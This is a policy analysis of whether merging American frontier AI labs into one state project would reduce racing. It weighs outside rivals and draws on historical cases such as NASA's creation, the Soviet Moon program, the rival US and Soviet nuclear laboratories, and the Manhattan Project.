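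If the London researchers stayed outside the merged project, they would know nearly everything its staff knew on the first day. They would still need computing power, which Google now provides, and would probably fall behind within months without it. If a British or European sponsor with enough chips backed them, they could become the project's closest rival.

Data centers abroad are harder for the US government to control than the American companies that use them. In 2025 OpenAI announced a large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42. The US government can give orders to OpenAI and restrict exports of new chips, but chips already in Abu Dhabi are also under Emirati law. If OpenAI joined the merger and withdrew from the campus, G42 might look for another tenant, possibly a Chinese company, since Chinese companies already use restricted American chips in data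 centers abroad.

Washington would have the most influence over allies that still needed American chips. It could offer them access to the project's models in return for barring rival developers from their computers. Allies would join by treaty or contract, because the Defense Production Act could not compel them.

### How outsiders keep up

Outsiders learn from the frontier labs in several ways, and a merger would affect each differently.

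A merger would probably help outside developers most with hiring. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta. A merger would give more people a reason to leave, including those who disliked working for the government or whose team lost a dispute over which designs to keep. A classified project would also exclude some people who wanted to stay, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. California law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Good pay and interesting work might keep most researchers in the merged lab, but a few dozen experienced ones could be enough to start a serious rival if someone gave them chips.

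Outsiders would probably learn less from published research, because a state project would be unlikely to share its discoveries as Google once did. Knowing that a method worked helped DeepSeek follow OpenAI, and secrecy could hide that too. But universities and outside companies would continue to publish, and researchers who left the project could remember what they had learned.

Copying from a model's outputs requires access to the model. A company that Anthropic blocks can now try OpenAI or Google instead. A single project could apply one set of defenses to every American frontier model, or stop selling them. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could gain a lasting advantage by training on feedback from users. A project that withdrew its products would lose that feedback as well as the revenue.

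A merger cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can run Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. A small company that starts from such a model can skip the first and most expensive stage of training, so control of the largest data centers would do less to stop it. Bringing Amazon and Meta into the merger could end new American open-weight releases, but Chinese ones would continue. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

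Theft could erase a lead overnight, since anyone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computing power to run it. Pooling every lab's work would make each successful theft more damaging, though better security would make theft harder. Departing staff could also take secrets with them.

### When outsiders would bring the pressure back

The project could slow down if its closest outside rival were far behind and likely to stay there. Suppose every American frontier lab joined and the nearest domestic rival were Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. At the frontier's former pace, Amazon would reach the project's current level in about six months. It would take nearly a year at half that pace, or about four months if it hired enough of the project's former staff to go one and a half times as fast. In each case, China's Kimi, 93 days behind, would probably get there first if it kept up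 the frontier's former pace. Amazon would then add little to the pressure that China already created.

Like Chinese labs, outsiders that rely on copying might slow down if the project did. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But Amazon, Meta and Mistral employ people who can do original research.

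Domestic pressure would return quickly if any lab within a few weeks of the frontier stayed out, or if a group of leading researchers left for a company with large data centers. The project's managers would then face much the same choice as OpenAI's managers do now. They might feel more pressure, because losing to a private company would embarrass the officials who had defended the merger.

Outsiders could also put financial pressure on the merged project without ever catching up. If the project relied on sales, it would lose customers as soon as outsiders offered good enough models at lower prices, which they already do for much professional work. Secure public funding would let it do without those customers, so Congress would need to fund the pause as well as the merger.

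### The powers needed to hold outsiders back

Critics of a merger can object that keeping outsiders far behind would require wide powers over people who had done nothing dangerous. Officials would have to know who owned large numbers of chips and what those owners used them for. If outsiders could advance with better methods instead of more chips, officials might also want to restrict what researchers published or where they worked. Such rules would meet constitutional objections. Rozenshtein notes that it is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects a company's decisions about how to train a model.

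Supporters can reply that few data centers can train a frontier model from scratch, so controls could begin with those and leave ordinary research alone. That is a good answer for the first year or two, but better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a limit on training would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep the same capability out of reach, and would then cover many more companies and universities.

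A narrower power would target dangerous systems wherever they appeared. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This power could stop a reckless developer outside the merger without denying computing power to careful ones.

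A merged project's pause might last only if the government could also restrain developers outside it, for example by controlling the largest data centers. But the government could use the same powers to slow or stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without a merger. Supporters would then have to justify the merger by what pooling the labs' resources adds, which is mainly a longer lead over China.

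## The creation of NASA and the space race

In 1958 the United States moved many rocket and satellite projects from competing military services into one civilian agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Over the next decade, it raced the Soviet Union to the Moon. The merger seems to have moved rivalry from inside the country to the international level, but the Soviet Union had already launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and that could explain both the merger and the race.

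### Space work before NASA

The American military services were competing over satellites before anyone could build one. In 1946, when the Navy was already proposing a satellite, General Curtis LeMay of the Army Air Forces gave RAND three weeks to study the idea for his own service. Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, a chapter of NASA's documentary history of the space program, suggests that LeMay wanted to claim the field before the Navy did. In 1948 the Pentagon told a committee to coordinate the satellite studies and eliminate duplication, but the services kept working separately.

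President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers wanted spy satellites, and hoped that a scientific satellite would first establish the right to orbit over other countries. In 1955 a Pentagon committee turned down an Army rocket, partly because of its obvious military ties, and chose Vanguard, a Navy research rocket that engineers would have to build almost from scratch. The Army's team, led by the German engineer Wernher von Braun, had little faith in Vanguard. In 1956 a White House aide recorded a report that the Army could have a satellite ready by January 1957 for $2 million to $5 million, but the administration refused to let it try. Vanguard's cost rose to about ten times the original estimate of $15 million to $20 million.

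The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, and a much heavier satellite carrying a dog a month later. On December 6, an American Vanguard rocket rose about a yard above its launch pad, fell back and exploded, according to NASA's history of its origins. Von Braun's team, which finally had permission to launch, put the first American satellite, Explorer I, into orbit on January 31, 1958.

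The early American satellite program is a warning to anyone planning to merge AI labs about picking one design too early. The United States had a backup only because a competing team had kept working, partly against orders. Day writes that the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began building Explorer I while the White House still forbade it.

But Sputnik also made the domestic competition more wasteful. Six days after the launch, the Air Force combined its three proposals for human spaceflight into a spaceplane program called Dyna-Soar. The Army proposed its own spy satellite later that month. In December, the Air Force created a Directorate of Astronautics, which its civilian superiors abolished three days later. Eisenhower thought the services were more interested in claiming territory than in doing their jobs. Foreign pressure had evidently increased the rivalry at home, so more competition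 abroad did not simply mean less of it domestically.

### What moved into NASA

The first merger was entirely military. In February 1958, Eisenhower gave control of the services' space programs to a new Pentagon body, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). He initially saw no need for a civilian agency because he expected it to duplicate ARPA's work. Scientists objected that military control would limit their research, and Vice President Richard Nixon argued that a separate civilian program would do more for America's standing abroad. Eisenhower agreed in March and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 29.

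The law put NASA in charge of American space activities except those primarily associated with weapons, military operations or national defense. It also let the president transfer related work from other agencies for four years, as the text in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) sets out. Eisenhower used that power in stages:

| Date | What moved | Size |
|---|---|---|
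| October 1, 1958 | The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research agency that became NASA's core | About 8,000 staff |
| October 1, 1958 | Vanguard, and lunar probes, scientific satellites and large rocket projects from ARPA and the Air Force | $117 million, plus Vanguard's funds |
| December 3, 1958 | The Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, except its weapons work | 2,300 staff |
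| November 1959 to July 1960 | The Saturn rocket, then von Braun's division of the Army | Several thousand staff, including about 150 Germans |

The funding figure comes from the National Archives' *Executive Order 10783* (1958), and the laboratory's staff count comes from TIME's *the administration battle for brains*. TIME described "bitter Army opposition" to the transfers, and the December order was a compromise that let the Army temporarily keep von Braun's team. Even though the president commanded both organizations, he needed almost two years after signing the law to move the engineers he wanted.

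The best evidence that pooling saved money is the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, which records an October 1959 meeting about that last transfer. Two very large rockets were in development at about $750 million each. NASA's head, Keith Glennan, expected a combined program to cost between $750 million and $1 billion, which would save a third to a half. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep von Braun's team in the Defense Department, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders supported the transfer because they saw no clear military need for such a rocket.

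Eisenhower approved this last big step in the merger, justifying it partly by calling the large rocket the key to "successful competition." Yet he had spent two years trying to keep the country out of an expensive space race. After Sputnik, he had told officials not to discuss whether the Army could have reached orbit first, because that would make it look like a race.

### The rivals that stayed outside

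NASA never absorbed the whole American space effort. The Air Force kept Dyna-Soar, its long-range missiles and much of its rocket development. According to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), Eisenhower had also ordered a secret team from the CIA and the Air Force in early 1958 to build CORONA, a spy satellite that returned film to Earth. The NRO was itself a secret when it was created in 1961, and its main parts still belonged to the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy, according to the National Security Archive.

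The military merger did not last either. In September 1959, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy moved military space work from ARPA back to the services and put the Air Force in charge of military rockets. That spring, the Army and Navy, which were losing ground to the Air Force, had asked for a single military space agency, and the Air Force had objected. By January 1960, Eisenhower was asking Congress to drop the idea of one national program, writing in his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments* (1960) that a single civil-military program "does not exist and is in fact unattainable."

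Rivalry with NASA replaced some of the old rivalry between the services. Day's clearest example involves two upper stages, the parts of a rocket that fire after the first stage burns out. NASA told the Air Force about its planned Vega stage at a meeting in December 1958. The Air Force was considering a similar stage, Agena B, but didn't mention it and went on to develop it in secret. NASA found out gradually and canceled Vega a year later, after the country had wasted $16 million. Congress had created a liaison committee to prevent this kind of duplication.

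Later disputes were about who would fly people in space. In November 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed merging NASA's Gemini program, which was building a two-person spacecraft, with an Air Force version under Pentagon control. NASA's head, James Webb, defeated the proposal by arguing that the Moon landing depended on Gemini. In December 1963, McNamara canceled the Air Force's Dyna-Soar spaceplane and gave the service a military space station project instead.

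Some rivalry did end, as the Army left the space business and only one organization was now building a rocket to send people to the Moon. Some of the remaining duplication was useful. NASA's work with the Weather Bureau on weather satellites went badly, but the Air Force had secretly developed its own design, which a later civilian satellite used.

### Gagarin, the Bay of Pigs and the Moon

Soviet successes continued after NASA opened. In 1959, Soviet probes made the first flight past the Moon and the first impact on it, and took the first pictures of its far side, according to NASA's timeline. On April 12, 1961, Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later, Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

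President John F. Kennedy had shown little urgency about the Moon until then. Apollo Explorer's *Funding* lists the budget figures for fiscal 1962, which began in July 1961. In March, NASA asked to raise the budget of Apollo, its program for a spacecraft that could reach the Moon, from $29.5 million to $72.1 million. The White House budget office kept it at $29.5 million. After Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs, Apollo received $160 million, more than five times as much. NASA's organization barely changed between March and the summer, so the merger cannot explain the increase.

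The effects of Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs on Kennedy's decision are harder to separate. On April 14, before the invasion began, Kennedy was already asking advisers how to catch up in space, which suggests that Gagarin's flight alone would have led to some response. On April 20, just after the defeat, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win." On May 25 he asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade.

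Webb and McNamara had recommended this in a joint memo, in which they called prestige missions "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war." Kennedy was blunter in private, telling Webb in a recorded meeting in November 1962 that the priority was to beat the Russians to the Moon and adding, "I'm not that interested in space." These remarks are better evidence of his motives than his speeches because he had no public audience to impress.

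The money followed. The table combines NASA and military figures from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* with shares of federal spending from *Budget of NASA*:

| Fiscal year | NASA budget | Share of federal spending | Military space budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $331 million | 0.16% | $490 million |
| 1960 | $524 million | 0.43% | $561 million |
| 1961 | $964 million | 0.76% | $814 million |
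| 1962 | $1,825 million | 1.18% | $1,298 million |
| 1963 | $3,673 million | 2.29% | $1,550 million |
| 1964 | $5,100 million | 3.52% | $1,599 million |
| 1965 | $5,250 million | 4.31% | $1,574 million |
| 1966 | $5,175 million | 4.41% | $1,689 million |

NASA's budget nearly tripled between 1959 and 1961, before Kennedy's decision could affect it. Some of that growth was funding transferred from the Pentagon with projects such as Saturn. But total American space spending, which such transfers do not change, still rose from $785 million to $1.8 billion, then tripled by 1963. Military space spending also more than tripled between 1959 and 1966, so the new civilian agency did not replace the military program.

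### Did the merger move the race abroad?

The international race was under way before NASA existed. In July 1955 the White House announced that it would launch a scientific satellite, and Soviet leaders approved their own the following month. Both countries had also begun trying to reach the Moon. An American lunar probe exploded on August 17, 1958, and a Soviet one failed on September 23, a week before NASA opened.

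There is little sign that NASA's creation made the Soviet Union try harder. Soviet leaders did not formally commit to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon until August 1964, six years after the Space Act and three years after Kennedy's speech. Feuding among Soviet rocket designers contributed to the delay, but the timing suggests that the leadership was responding to Apollo, a huge program with a public goal, rather than to the reorganization that created NASA.

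The Soviet response to Gemini was faster and more reckless. In October 1964, five months before Gemini first carried a crew, the Soviet Union launched three cosmonauts in a modified capsule originally built for one. Engineers made room by leaving out their spacesuits and ejection seats. A visible American program and a Soviet leadership that wanted to be first were enough to produce this kind of risk, without an American merger.

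The historian McDougall, whose *...The Heavens and the Earth* Day cites on Eisenhower's reaction to Sputnik, argued that the launch led the American government to take charge of technological progress for the sake of national power. On this view, Sputnik caused both NASA and the race, so we would expect racing to increase after the merger even if the merger had no effect.

The merger probably did contribute indirectly, by making it easier for a president to escalate once he wanted to. When Johnson asked for advice in April 1961, von Braun was working for NASA and already developing Saturn. He replied that the United States had "an excellent chance" of landing a crew on the Moon first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. Without one agency that had the rocket, the engineers and a civilian mission, Kennedy might have chosen a smaller response.

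Creating NASA may also have made the space race less dangerous. In 1960, Air Force planners proposed a lunar base that could later hold weapons aimed at Earth, and Dyna-Soar's backers wanted it to be able to drop nuclear bombs from orbit. A space race run by the Air Force would have looked much more like preparation for war. Kennedy's administration gave its prestige missions to a civilian agency and required the military to show a clear military need for its own projects, which it could not do for many of them.

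### Kennedy's offer of a joint mission

Kennedy tried to end the race he had accelerated. He suggested cooperation to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, without success. On September 20, 1963, six weeks after the two countries signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, he told the United Nations that the possibilities for cooperation included "a joint expedition to the moon."

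John Logsdon, a leading historian of American space policy and general editor of the NASA volume that includes Day's chapter, concluded that Kennedy was serious about working with the Soviet Union. The strongest evidence is a private order of November 12, 1963, in which Kennedy told Webb to develop proposals for cooperation, including on lunar landings. Kennedy also had practical reasons to want a partner, because Apollo was becoming expensive and Congress had begun to cut NASA's budget requests.

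The offer alarmed members of Congress who had voted for Apollo as a way to beat the Soviet Union. Albert Thomas, who led the House subcommittee that handled NASA's budget, wrote to Kennedy to ask whether he still wanted a strong national program. Kennedy replied that the country could cooperate best from a position of strength. Congress then barred NASA from spending its 1964 appropriation on a joint lunar landing without congressional consent.

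Moscow never formally accepted Kennedy's proposal. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had been warming to the idea, but Kennedy's assassination on November 22 ended the exchange, and Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Johnson publicly remained open to cooperation while pressing ahead with Apollo. Nobody can know whether Kennedy and Khrushchev would have reached a deal. But the reaction in Congress supports Davidson and Hadshar's concern that a project created to beat a rival is politically hard to redirect, even for the president who launched it.

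### The schedule before Apollo 1

On January 27, 1967, less than four weeks before their planned launch, a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee inside their Apollo capsule during a launch rehearsal. The capsule was full of pure oxygen at high pressure and contained a lot of flammable material. Its inner hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out.

The program had shown signs of hurry beforehand. In December 1965, Apollo's program director, Samuel Phillips, sent the contractor, North American Aviation, a scathing review of its late and poor-quality work. The company delivered the capsule in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers ordered hundreds more afterward. Flight director Gene Kranz later recalled telling his staff, "We were too gung ho about the schedule."

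The Apollo 1 fire had other causes besides schedule pressure. NASA had chosen pure oxygen because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, and had used it safely on earlier spacecraft. The accident board criticized design, manufacturing and quality control, but could not determine exactly what started the fire. Haste probably made those problems harder to catch, but a slower program with the same cabin design could also have had a fire.

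The timing fits poorly with the expectation that a leader will use its lead for safety. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew since March 1965, while NASA had flown 10 Gemini crews. NASA was apparently ahead, but it could not be sure what the Soviet Union was preparing, and it still had Kennedy's deadline to meet. The deadline had itself become a source of pressure, even though no American competitor was trying to land on the Moon.

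After the fire, NASA grounded its astronauts for more than 20 months. Engineers redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and changed the cabin atmosphere used on the launch pad. So a state project in an international race could stop for a long time, but this one did so only after three astronauts died. NASA still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

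By fiscal 1970, which included the first Moon landing, NASA's budget was 29% below its 1965 peak. This suggests a state can spend less on a race once it is confident of winning. But NASA had also finished building much of what it needed, and the Vietnam War was competing for money.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Like NASA's founders, the leaders of a merged AI project could save money by ending duplicate work, but would probably leave some capable groups outside the project. If one of those groups was a secret military AI program, the merged project might be as slow to learn about its work as NASA was to learn about Agena B. Whether or not the labs had merged, an American president could respond to a Chinese success by setting a public deadline, as Kennedy did after Soviet successes in space.

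The organizations that NASA absorbed already belonged to the government or, like the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked for it under contract, so Eisenhower could transfer them by order, without buying out shareholders or fighting companies in court. The companies that built rockets stayed private and competed for NASA's contracts.

The race to the Moon also had a clear finish. Once Americans had landed, the Soviet Union could not take the achievement away, and NASA could safely shrink. If Arbel and Tokson are right that the AI race has no finish line, a government would never reach a similar point at which it could scale back. A lead in AI is also likely to be harder to keep than a lead in space, because a rival may be able to copy a model by querying or downloading it, which the Soviet Union could not do with a Saturn rocket. A badly built Apollo capsule endangered only its crew, so Kennedy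 and Khrushchev lacked the shared fear of catastrophe that might persuade Washington and Beijing to slow down together.

Almost nobody could make money from space in 1958. During its long pause after the Apollo 1 fire, NASA had no paying customers to lose and no investors waiting for a return. A merged AI project that kept selling its models would have both customers and investors. A publicly funded project would be closer to NASA, whose managers still rushed to meet a president's deadline.

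## Rivalry inside state weapons and space programs

The Soviet government owned every laboratory, factory and launch pad in its Moon program, yet its rocket designers were still competing with each other when the Americans landed. They fought over money, factory time and the support of a few powerful officials, even though they had no shareholders or paying customers. Teams in a merged AI project could compete in the same way.

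### The Soviet Moon program

Soviet rockets came from state design bureaus, each led by a chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik and Yuri Gagarin, and by the early 1960s other designers wanted some of its work. According to *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (Erickson, 2018), Soviet leaders deliberately set the bureaus against each other to limit the chief designers' power and increase production. Nikita Khrushchev favored Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer who had hired Khrushchev's son.

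Korolev also fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, over fuel for the N1, Korolev's Moon rocket. Korolev wanted supercold propellants, which could lift more. Glushko wanted propellants that could sit in a rocket's tanks for long periods, because missiles had to be ready to launch at any time. In the summer of 1962 a commission sided with Korolev and chose engines by Nikolai Kuznetsov, a newcomer to rocketry. Glushko then joined forces with Chelomei, and in 1967 they won approval for a competing Moon rocket, the UR-700, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, by the historian Asif Siddiqi. Siddiqi compares this to a NASA contractor losing a competition and building its own version anyway.

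The Soviet Union committed itself to a Moon landing on August 3, 1964, three months after NASA had put an uncrewed Apollo test craft into orbit. Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, describes a draft of the secret decree that he found in a Moscow archive. It split the lunar work between two bureaus:

| Project | Lead designer | Planned date | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land a cosmonaut on the Moon | Korolev | 1967–68 | 700 million rubles |
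| Fly a cosmonaut around the Moon, and photograph it from orbit | Chelomei | 1965–66 | 400 million rubles |
| Land robotic probes | Korolev | 1965 | 130 million rubles |

A third designer, Mikhail Yangel, agreed to build the engine stage for Korolev's lander. Glushko took no direct part in the landing.

Chelomei therefore got about a third of the planned lunar budget. NASA used the same type of spacecraft to fly around the Moon and to carry its landing crews there, while the Soviet Union planned a different rocket and spacecraft for each mission. The money was not all wasted, since 250 million of Chelomei's 400 million rubles were for a launch pad and the Proton rocket, which flew for decades.

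Korolev tried to end the split in 1965 by asking for all of Chelomei's lunar work to stop. Siddiqi's longer history, *Challenge to Apollo*, which NASA published, describes a commission's visits to both bureaus that September. Chelomei's deputies showed wooden models of their spacecraft, while Korolev's engineers had at least ten metal ones. The government canceled Chelomei's spacecraft but kept his rocket, and told Korolev to build a new spacecraft to fly on it. The government still kept the flight around the Moon separate from the landing, because it wanted a success in time for the Russian Revolution's 50th anniversary in 1967.

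Soviet designers could also reopen questions that the leadership had settled. NASA's engineers had argued over how to reach the lunar surface too, but after the agency decided in 1962 to send a small lander down from lunar orbit, they built it. Soviet leaders chose the same method in 1964. Two years later Chelomei proposed flying straight to the surface instead, and in November 1967 the leadership told him to design a rocket and spacecraft for a landing. By then Apollo was close to its first crewed flights. The Soviet designers kept fighting each other, although some models of rivalry inside groups predict that people fight their colleagues less as an outside contest intensifies.

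All four N1 launches failed before the first stage finished burning. RussianSpaceWeb gives the dates as February 21 and July 3, 1969, June 27, 1971, and November 23, 1972. On the second attempt, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed, an engine sucked in debris and exploded, and the rocket fell back onto its launch pad, according to daviddarling.info. The first stage had 30 engines, and nobody had ever fired the complete stage on the ground. Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's deputies, had resigned in 1964 after a bitter argument over ground testing.

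A test stand would have required time and money, and the program lacked both. Infighting was partly to blame, but the program had also started three years after Kennedy's, and the military, which controlled much of the funding, wanted missiles. Two defense ministers in a row opposed going to the Moon at all. Siddiqi still calls the chaos among the designers one of the key factors in the N1's failure. That seems fair, although a united program with the same budget might have failed too. By January 1973 the landing project had cost about 2.4 billion rubles, more than three times the decree's estimate.

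The fuel dispute did produce one good engine design. When Glushko took over the program in 1974 and ordered everything from the N1 destroyed, Kuznetsov hid 94 of the engines. Almost 20 years later, an American company imported one and praised its modern technology.

### A second bomb laboratory

In the United States, the idea of competing nuclear weapons laboratories came partly from Congress. Around the end of 1949, Senator Brien McMahon and the physicist Edward Teller were angry that government advisers opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. They discussed moving the work to a new laboratory whose competition might push Los Alamos, which had developed the atomic bomb, to work harder, according to Physics and History's *How did Livermore get invloved anyway?* (2020). The Atomic Energy Commission opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

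Los Alamos and Livermore competed for weapons assignments and scientific credit. Los Alamos scientists were annoyed when newspapers credited Livermore with the first successful hydrogen bomb test, which Los Alamos had run. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed the next year.

Livermore opened only two months before Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb on November 1, 1952. The new laboratory could therefore have sped up that bomb only if the prospect of a competitor had already made Los Alamos work faster. This casts doubt on the view, which Washington Monthly attributes to historians, that the rivalry between the two laboratories gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner.

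The evidence that rivalry helped is stronger for later weapons. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) found that competition was productive and widened the range of designs, because Livermore's job was to try different approaches from Los Alamos. Sybil Francis's thesis on the two laboratories, *Warhead politics*, lists several influences on their behavior, including military demand, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and congressional support for competition. The rule kept Livermore from copying Los Alamos, and the armed services could turn down Livermore's designs.

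The Soviet Union soon had a similar arrangement. In 1955 it opened a second weapons laboratory in the Urals, Chelyabinsk-70, and moved some staff there from the first, Arzamas-16. The usual explanations are that officials wanted competition and a backup farther from the western border in case of war. The new laboratory soon designed warheads that entered service, but it is hard to tell whether the older one would have designed them as quickly.

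The clearest harm from this rivalry came from nuclear testing. In his memoirs, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked at Arzamas-16, described trying in 1962 to stop the two laboratories from each exploding a large bomb of nearly the same design. He believed that fallout from the unnecessary test would kill people. He appealed to the minister in charge and then to Khrushchev, but both tests went ahead.

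### Thor, Jupiter and Polaris

In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force each wanted to build a 1,500-mile missile. The winner would gain a new military role and years of funding. Nobody had firmly decided which service should build what. A US Department of Defense missile history describes a committee in the 1940s that avoided controversy wherever it could, which left the services free to duplicate each other's work.

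In late 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved two missiles, Thor for the Air Force and Jupiter for the Army and Navy. A second missile could be insurance if the first failed. *The Great Missile Hoax*, a 1957 Air & Space Forces Magazine article that took the Air Force's side, accepted this reasoning but argued that Jupiter had not turned out to be a real alternative. Kistiakowsky, a White House science adviser, broadly agreed. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, he called the missiles very similar in performance but different enough to need separate ground equipment, training and spare parts. He recommended keeping only Thor, which was closer to production.

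Wilson had already decided in November 1956 that the Air Force would operate Jupiter, which left the Army developing a missile it could not use. In August 1957 he ordered a three-man committee to merge the two programs and end what Time called a "bitter and expensive" rivalry. The committee missed its September deadline and was still deliberating when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4. Six days later, President Eisenhower approved rapid development of both missiles. Minutes that ICAAD has put online show him asking what difference it made whether the Army or the Air Force ran the test firings.

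A foreign success stopped this merger and let the domestic rivalry continue. A Chinese breakthrough could do the same to a half-finished merger of AI labs, if officials decided that combining teams would take too long. In the missile program, the extra speed brought little benefit. The United States deployed Thor in Britain and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey, but had withdrawn both by the end of 1963.

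The Navy did better by leaving the contest. Watson writes in a journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that the Navy had missed an early chance to lead in ballistic missiles partly because its own bureaus fought over who would develop them. In November 1955 the Navy created a Special Projects Office for the job. The office first had to adapt Jupiter, whose liquid fuel was hard to store and handle at sea.

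Livermore gave the Navy another option. At a naval conference in 1956, Teller promised a compact one-megaton warhead within five years. A missile carrying it could be much smaller. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the solid-fuel design that followed would weigh about 30,000 pounds. Jupiter weighed more than three times as much. Wilson let the Navy drop Jupiter that December and develop its own missile, Polaris. After Sputnik, officials set an earlier deadline, and the first submarine went to sea with 16 Polaris missiles in November 1960. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, that was five years ahead of schedule.

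Of the cases here, Polaris best supports internal rivalry, because a young laboratory that needed a success offered the Navy what it wanted. It also shows the risk of a bold promise and a rushed schedule. The first Polaris warheads fell short of a megaton, and engineers later found that a mechanical safety device could jam, which meant many of the warheads might not have exploded.

### Why some contests worked better

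The table gives the likely effects of each rivalry. Few of them are certain, because nobody can rerun the programs without the competition.

| Rivals | Speed | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet lunar designers | Slower, because leaders kept reopening decisions | Separate rockets and spacecraft for overlapping missions | Probably worse, because split budgets left less for ground tests |
| Los Alamos and Livermore | Faster for small warheads, with little effect on the first hydrogen bomb | A second permanent laboratory | Mixed, because each could check the other's work but both wanted to win assignments |
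| Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 | Unclear | A second permanent laboratory | Worse in at least one case, the duplicate test |
| Thor and Jupiter | Little useful gain | Two sets of equipment, training and spare parts | No clear effect |
| Polaris and Jupiter | Faster for a missile suited to submarines | A new missile, but no further spending on an unsuitable one | Safer fuel at sea, but a warhead with a faulty safety device |

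Khrushchev and Wilson both set up rivalries on purpose, but that did not make the rivalries useful. Livermore helped most when it offered something different from Los Alamos. Thor and Jupiter did nearly the same job, so the second missile added little once the first worked.

It also mattered whether anyone could make a losing designer stop. Vasily Mishin, who succeeded Korolev and presided over the N1's failures, later said that Soviet space projects had needed more open competition, with independent reviews and an "open selection of winners," instead of contests decided by secrecy and political favors. Mishin had a reputation to defend, but his complaint fits Glushko's case. Glushko lost the engine contest in 1962 and helped start a rival Moon rocket five years later.

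NASA's contractors also competed, but the agency chose the winners and kept representatives at their factories. Erickson thinks this explains much of Apollo's success. His account relies heavily on interviews with Joseph Gavin, who ran the lunar lander program at one of the contractors, so it may make the American side look more harmonious than it was. Even so, no losing contractor got public money to build a second Saturn rocket.

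Rivals who shared information also wasted less. According to Time, Air Force technicians sat in on the Navy's development of Polaris to learn about solid fuel. In the Soviet program, by contrast, an engineer might not know what the next department was doing.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project had less internal rivalry than any of these programs. General Leslie Groves controlled its money and sites. Its scientists tried several ways of making bomb fuel at once, but the teams were not separate organizations with their own patrons. When one design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in the summer of 1944, Robert Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around another within weeks. Critics of the comparison with AI point out that the project made one product for one customer, while AI labs already sell to millions.

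The project also shows that a unified state program can keep its pace after its original rival drops out. It began because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, members of Alsos, an American intelligence mission, reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb program. The work in New Mexico did not slow down. CERN Courier describes a "race against the clock" to assemble the bombs and calls it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue. Scientists there tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

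Historians and participants have explained this in several ways:

- **Japan.** The United States was still at war, and officials hoped the bomb would end the fighting sooner. They were not racing a Japanese bomb, since it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build one.
- **The Soviet Union.** Some officials already saw the bomb as a way to restrain Moscow after the war.
- **Money.** The project cost about $2 billion, and officials expected Congress to ask what the country had received for it.
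- **The scientists' own motives.** Truthout describes a mixture of "false urgency and genuine fascination." Some also thought the world had to see the bomb before governments would agree to control it.
- **Secrecy.** Groves wanted each person to know as little as possible about the whole project, so many employees had no way of learning what Alsos had found.

The war with Japan is probably enough to explain why officials kept going, so this case is an imperfect test of what a leader would do in peacetime. The other explanations help show why so few people inside the project objected. They also suggest that a project can gain new reasons to hurry after it starts. An AI project that began as a race with China could later keep hurrying because of the threat from criminals, an upcoming budget hearing or the discoveries its researchers hope to make.

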